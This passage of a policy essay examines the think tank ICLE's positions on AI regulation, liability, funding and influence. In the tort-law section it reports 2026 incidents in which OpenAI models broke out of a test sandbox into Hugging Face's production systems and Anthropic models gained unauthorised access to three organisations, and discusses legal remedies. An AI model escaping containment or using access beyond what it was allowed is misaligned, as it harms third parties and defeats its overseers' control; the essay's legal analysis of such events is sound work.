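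In June 2023 ICLE repeated the complaint about breadth and criticised several proposed amendments. It warned that the EU might "essentially ban" open-source developers from providing generative models. The final Act regulates such models rather than banning them. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Llama and Mistral, both known for open-weight models, among those subject to binding duties. ICLE also objected to a complete ban on facial recognition in public, asking whether the authorities might use it to find lost children or victims of trafficking. The Act restricts live facial recognition by the police but allows it for those searches.

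ICLE also objected that a high-risk system would need a new assessment whenever it learned something its developers had not expected. The Act kept a milder version of this requirement, which exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. American regulators use a similar method for medical software, and ICLE wants them to extend it.

The March 2025 filing mentions the Act in a single sentence, as an example of a law that does not account for how varied AI is. This criticism is too sweeping, since the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular high-risk uses. But Verfassungsblog (2026) partly supports it, reporting that technical standards under the Act must serve fields as different as healthcare and policing. A standard that works in one field can be "close to meaningless" in another, and qualified assessors are scarce.

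### Chatbots and the First Amendment

ICLE has also resisted intervention from officials who share some of its aims. In July 2026 the Republican-led FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The agency suggested that a developer might deceive customers by training a chatbot to give ideologically slanted answers to factual questions, and that the FTC Act could override state laws that required such deception.

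ICLE agreed that national rules would be better than fifty sets of state rules, but asked for substantial changes. Developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose training material and set policies for a chatbot's answers, much as search engines do when they rank results. ICLE concluded that the First Amendment protects those choices. The FTC can still punish deceptive advertising, but only if the advertising makes a concrete claim that would mislead a reasonable customer. The developers whose terms ICLE examined, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all warn users that their chatbots make mistakes. ICLE knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act. It wants Congress to preempt state law, but did not accept that the existing statute gives the commission that power.

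The filing is good evidence that ICLE distrusts regulators regardless of party. It also narrows the claim that existing law is enough. If warnings defeat most complaints about wrong answers, and the Constitution bars the FTC from treating inaccurate speech as an injury in itself, then Section 5 covers how companies advertise chatbots but little of what the chatbots tell people.

### Severe and irreversible harm

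The case for waiting is weaker when the possible harm is very large. If H in the error-cost example rises from 100 to 1,000, while p stays at 0.2 and B at 50, allowing the practice has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Forbidding it still has an expected loss of 40, so a regulator should forbid it. A ban remains the better choice unless p falls below about 5%. Waiting a year for information could also add an expected loss of as much as 200, if all the harm could occur in that first year.

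Milder rules also become easier to justify as H rises. Suppose mandatory testing costs 10 and prevents a quarter of the expected harm. Testing saves 5 when H is 100, which is less than it costs, but it saves 50 when H is 1,000.

One reply is that a large enough guess about H can justify any restriction. In 2023 ICLE called it "irresponsible" to rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a threat to human existence, and pointed out that caution can also cause deaths. It cited research on Japan's retreat from nuclear power after Fukushima, which found that lower energy use led to more deaths. The benefits of AI may be as large as the dangers. If a ban would forgo benefits of 500, the expected loss from banning is 0.8 × 500 = 400, and allowing the practice is again the better choice.

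This is a good argument against a general ban on frontier AI. It is weaker against testing and incident reporting, which preserve most of the benefits. Nobody has reliable values for p, H or B, and that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming H is small.

### Tort law and the escaped agents

If governments don't regulate AI in advance, tort law has to address much of the harm it causes. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan thinks tort law can handle much of that harm. The article defends negligence, under which an injured person must show that a developer failed to take reasonable care. It argues that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would discourage useful releases, because developers would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. ICLE had suggested in 2023 that NTIA study strict liability or product liability for AI,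 so Ramakrishnan's position on liability is more protective of innovation than ICLE's.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that tort law alone cannot govern frontier AI. A company that investigates a danger may create evidence for future plaintiffs, so the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and from publishing what they find. Governments depend heavily on these companies to discover the risks. This is a serious problem for strategic forbearance, because liability under existing law may suppress the information regulators are waiting for.

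The other difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion can release a model in two ways. The cautious release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or $10 billion in expected damage. The more profitable release carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion, or $50 billion in expected damage. Because bankruptcy caps the developer's loss at $500 billion, under strict liability it expects to lose $5 billion either way and has no financial reason to be cautious. Negligence gives it some reason, since a careful company may escape liability altogether, but courts make mistakes, so the incentive is imperfect. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to empower independent parties to check their work.

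Events in 2026 tested existing law on a smaller scale. In July several OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no person had directly told them to. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, asked whether the federal computer-crime statute can apply to a company when the intruder is an AI agent. The Next Web observed that such statutes assume a human who acts with intent. ICLE found the same mismatch in the rules for pilots, but here it may leave a victim without a remedy.

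Civil claims also face gaps. According to Ramakrishnan, product liability does not cover models that escape while a company is using them internally. Negligence can cover an escape, but current tort law gives the victim no redress if an intruding model causes no tangible harm or loss of data and only forces the victim to spend money on security. Courts could close some of these gaps. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI that does something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it.

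Public enforcers have general powers too, and more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach. The FTC's earlier AI cases, such as the one against DoNotPay, are of limited help because they concerned false advertising. To treat poor containment as an unfair practice, the commission would have to show that it caused consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that no benefit outweighed it. That may be difficult when the direct victim is another technology company. Existing law therefore offers several possible routes to liability, but none is certain.

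The incidents don't clearly support advance rules either. California already had a frontier AI law, but it did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is uncertain and depends on one definition. Both examples support ICLE's view that legislators struggle to describe in advance the events that will matter.

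OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents anyway, which suggests that fear of liability does not always silence companies. But outsiders cannot tell how many incidents remain secret. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports were insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate. Lawfare cautioned against treating the breach simply as proof that AI needs regulation, and pointed to how OpenAI had told the story. The company's account did not describe negligence or a badly configured sandbox. Such accounts are a poor basis for a policy of waiting to learn before regulating, because a government that relies on them learns mainly what the company chooses to disclose.

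### Controlling capabilities and access

The blog's best answer to severe risk is *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026), published two months before the Hugging Face breach. Stout accepts that AI may be dangerous in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, but argues that the danger lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them. Companies could monitor access to the most sensitive functions and check customers' identities, as banks do. Stout also wants defensive AI to spread widely, so that many organisations can detect and stop attacks. Ramakrishnan partly agrees, noting that an openly released model that can hack may sometimes help defenders more than attackers.

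Stout's approach is more precise than a general licence for AI, but a legal duty to check customers would still be regulation in advance. The approach's weakness is that it mainly addresses misuse by outsiders. Checks on customers would have made no difference when OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own test, though widespread defensive AI might have limited the damage.

Stout opposes a different plan in which governments set safety goals and license private organisations to verify that AI systems meet them. Stout objects that developers would pay the verifiers, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, and that verifiers might be lenient with their clients. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, supports "regulatory markets", an idea related to the licensing plan, along with registration of frontier models and autonomous agents.

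The worry is reasonable, but the present voluntary system has a similar problem. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent groups that test frontier models and make up most of their staff. These groups also need the developers' permission to see the models. A legal right of access would remove the need for permission, and a government could pay for the tests or assign the verifiers so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

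## Who pays for the work and what influence it has had

In objecting to verifiers, Stout assumes that organisations may be lenient with the companies that fund them. The same suspicion applies to ICLE, which takes money from several companies whose interests its work tends to favour.

### Income and donors

ICLE names some of its supporters but does not publish how much each one gives. The disclosures page on Truth on the Market lists fifteen companies and trade associations that have given the centre general financial support, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Intel, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and SpaceX. The list mixes past and present donors and has no dates, so readers can't tell who pays now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are not on it, but the blog describes the list as incomplete.

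ICLE is the trading name of the corporation International Policy Network US, according to the 2024 tax return reproduced in Siviq's *International Policy Network Us Inc*. ProPublica's *International Policy Network* puts the corporation's revenue at $2.25 million in 2019, $5.83 million in 2020 and $7.37 million in 2024, when 96% came from contributions. The finances of ICLE's first nine years are unclear, because Manne became the corporation's president only on 24 December 2018 and its earlier returns don't cover ICLE. American charities must report their large donors to the tax authority but can withhold the names from the public.

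InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, found three grants to ICLE in donors' own filings: $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation in 2022, and $100,000 from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) in 2022. CCIA is a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. Together the grants make up about 8% of the $9.9 million in contributions ICLE received over those two years. The largest came from a free-market foundation, so technology companies are not the only donors with a stake in ICLE's views.

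Google probably still supports ICLE directly. Its list for 2025, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, names the groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its American policy team. One is "International Policy Network (IPN)". A London think tank once used that name too, but it closed in 2011, so ICLE is the likelier recipient. The list gives no amounts. It also includes CCIA, so some of Google's money may reach ICLE indirectly.

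Technology companies clearly support ICLE, but they could supply most of its income or only a small part. Its revenue more than doubled in 2020, when American enforcers were preparing cases against Google and Facebook. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that Amazon's funding of outside groups had surged as antitrust pressure on the company grew. Technology money could therefore plausibly explain ICLE's growth that year, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the donors' names.

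### What the money can affect

ICLE denies that anyone buys its conclusions. The blog's writers say they have never "changed our views or our analysis" for money, though they joke that perhaps nobody has offered enough. Each writer decides which relationships to disclose, and they do not regard those relationships as conflicts of interest.

The claim is believable, since Wright was defending Easterbrook on the blog before ICLE existed. But donors can influence the balance of published research without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten honest scholars study AI and competition, and five favour restraint. If companies pay only those five to work on the subject full time, most of the published research will favour restraint.

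Funding can also steer the choice of subjects. In July 2025 ICLE was offering outside researchers grants, typically of $10,000 to $50,000. The suggested topics included the Digital Markets Act, platforms and antitrust, which matter a great deal to ICLE's technology donors, but also employers' power over wages and the ownership of medical practices, which matter much less to them.

ICLE's funding is a better reason to doubt its surveys of the evidence than to doubt its logic. The source of the money doesn't determine whether Abbott's claim that rivals can replace the platforms' data is true, and readers can check the reasoning and look up the figures. It is much harder to check what an author left out, such as studies that point the other way or questions that the centre never took up.

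ICLE also shows signs of independence. Its donors disagree with one another. Film studios have fought Google over copyright, and cable companies have fought it over net neutrality. In June 2025 ICLE asked the antitrust agencies to challenge permits that shield established firms from competition, including in broadcasting and telecommunications, industries that include several of its donors. ICLE ended 2024 with net assets of $10.2 million, enough for about twenty months at that year's rate of spending, so it would have time to replace a donor it had offended.

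Groups that take Google's money don't always share its views. Google's list of recipients includes Public Knowledge, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, and the Carnegie Endowment, which published Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate frontier developers directly.

Still, ICLE could disclose more. Giorgio Monti, a competition scholar at Tilburg University, told ProMarket that the Centre on Regulation in Europe lists each project's funders and gives sponsors an independence policy before they sign up. ICLE's donors give general support, so it may have no project sponsors to list, but it could publish amounts and dates. Enforcers have reason to care about such details. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, Kanter, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, described a foreign official who attended training by experts apparently linked to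 the American government. The official later learned that companies under the official's scrutiny had funded it. Kanter called the wider problem a "crisis of expertise".

### Filings, careers and citations

Taking part in a public consultation is the weakest evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be contributors moving into government, then officials citing the work, and finally a decision traceable to it.

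Besides the AI filings already described, ICLE sent the White House science office comments on national AI priorities. But anyone can answer a consultation, and the results have often gone against ICLE. In 2020 Manne gave a House of Representatives investigation of digital markets a 44-page statement in favour of judging each case separately. The committee's Democratic majority then recommended breaking up dominant platforms and writing new rules for them. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's response to its 2023 consultation, recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI, although ICLE had urged more restraint.

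Many of the blog's contributors have worked in government. Abbott was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021. Wright and Noah Phillips, another guest author, are former FTC commissioners. Tad Lipsky, who sits on ICLE's board, was once acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition. Most of these officials joined the blog's circle after leaving office, so they bring it expertise and contacts but no control over current policy.

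A few contributors and affiliates now hold public posts. Andrew Mercado, a guest author, is an economist on the staff of the House Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust legislation. Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge since 1986, is both a guest author and an ICLE affiliate. In January 2026, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appointed Jonathan Williams as the agency's chief economist (FCC, 2026). Williams came from the University of North Carolina and was also an ICLE affiliate.

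The Williams appointment is somewhat relevant to AI because President Trump had asked the FCC a month earlier to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. But ICLE's affiliates are only loosely connected to it. ICLE hopes to hear from them about once a year, and attending an event or sharing a new publication counts as contact. None of these appointments is evidence that ICLE has shaped a decision on AI.

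The clearest citation is in an antitrust case, *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), in which a federal appeals court threw out a judgment against the chipmaker. The court quoted Manne and Wright's argument that first impressions of an innovative practice tend to be too suspicious. This shows that judges have used this part of the error-cost framework, but not that the article changed the result, because the court had other grounds for its decision.

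There is no known comparable citation of ICLE's work on AI. One may exist, since agency reports can run to hundreds of footnotes, but it would prove only that someone had read the filing, because agencies also cite comments they reject.

No known decision on AI traces back to ICLE. Its influence would be easiest to trace through its unusual ideas, such as preemption wording borrowed from airline law or an innovation-impact assessment for every new rule. Neither appears in Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. Other evidence of influence would be an official crediting ICLE by name, or a draft changing soon after ICLE made a criticism that other critics had not.

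### Preemption and the state laws

ICLE's main request has so far failed in Congress. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. The moratorium also lacked the federal transparency standards that ICLE wanted alongside preemption.

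The December 2025 order was closer to ICLE's aims than to its preferred method. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and ICLE wanted Congress to act. The order also asked the FTC for the policy statement on chatbots, whose legal basis ICLE later disputed. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its framework for a national law, and members introduced preemption bills that year, but the state laws went ahead.

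New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main duties.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
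| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

All three are ex ante regulation of the kind that ICLE wanted Congress to preempt. Their existence is a bigger defeat for ICLE than their content, since much of what California and New York require is transparency, which ICLE had accepted at the federal level. New York's act also covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it avoids the burden on small firms that ICLE fears. The Illinois audits go further and come closest to the mandatory assessments that ICLE resisted in 2023.

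### Delay and enforcement in Europe

The European record is also mixed. In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply that August. Most will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The delay is a form of strategic forbearance, but European officials wanted it mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. ICLE had objected that the duties in the drafts were badly designed, and the Omnibus left most of them in place.

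The EU has delayed its rules for particular uses of AI, but it is beginning to enforce those for the models themselves and has become stricter in supervising the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI following their agents' escapes, possibly before the end of the month.

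### Agreement without influence

Some officials make arguments similar to the blog's. On 26 March 2026 Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now". According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Baasch pointed to at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking one another. Abbott and ICLE argue much the same. But anyone who followed the industry could have noticed this competition, and Baasch's public remarks don't indicate where he got his view.

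American and European officials would have heard ICLE's main requests even if it had never filed a comment, because companies and politicians with far more leverage were making them too. OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to support preemption in March 2025, and Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate. In Europe, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025, and more than forty companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly requested a two-year pause the next month.

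Other think tanks made similar arguments, sometimes in the same consultation. In 2023 the R Street Institute warned NTIA about the cost of AI rules for small firms and open-source developers. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Chilson and Rinehart (2023) told the agency to identify market failures before acting. Think tanks were making similar arguments even before the debate about AI. Axios' *Big Tech marshals a right-leaning army of allies for antitrust fight* (2020) listed ICLE among many think tanks, trade groups and former officials urging caution about antitrust cases against technology companies.

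These voices are partly connected. Neil Chilson and Will Rinehart write for Truth on the Market as guests. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, cosigned their comment, and ICLE's 2024 tax return lists a $25,000 research grant to the institute. ICLE may therefore have some influence by supplying arguments and money that allied groups use. This influence is hard to detect. A legislator who hears the same point from five organisations may not know that some of them share authors or funding, and an outsider who sees the resulting vote can't tell which of the five influenced it.
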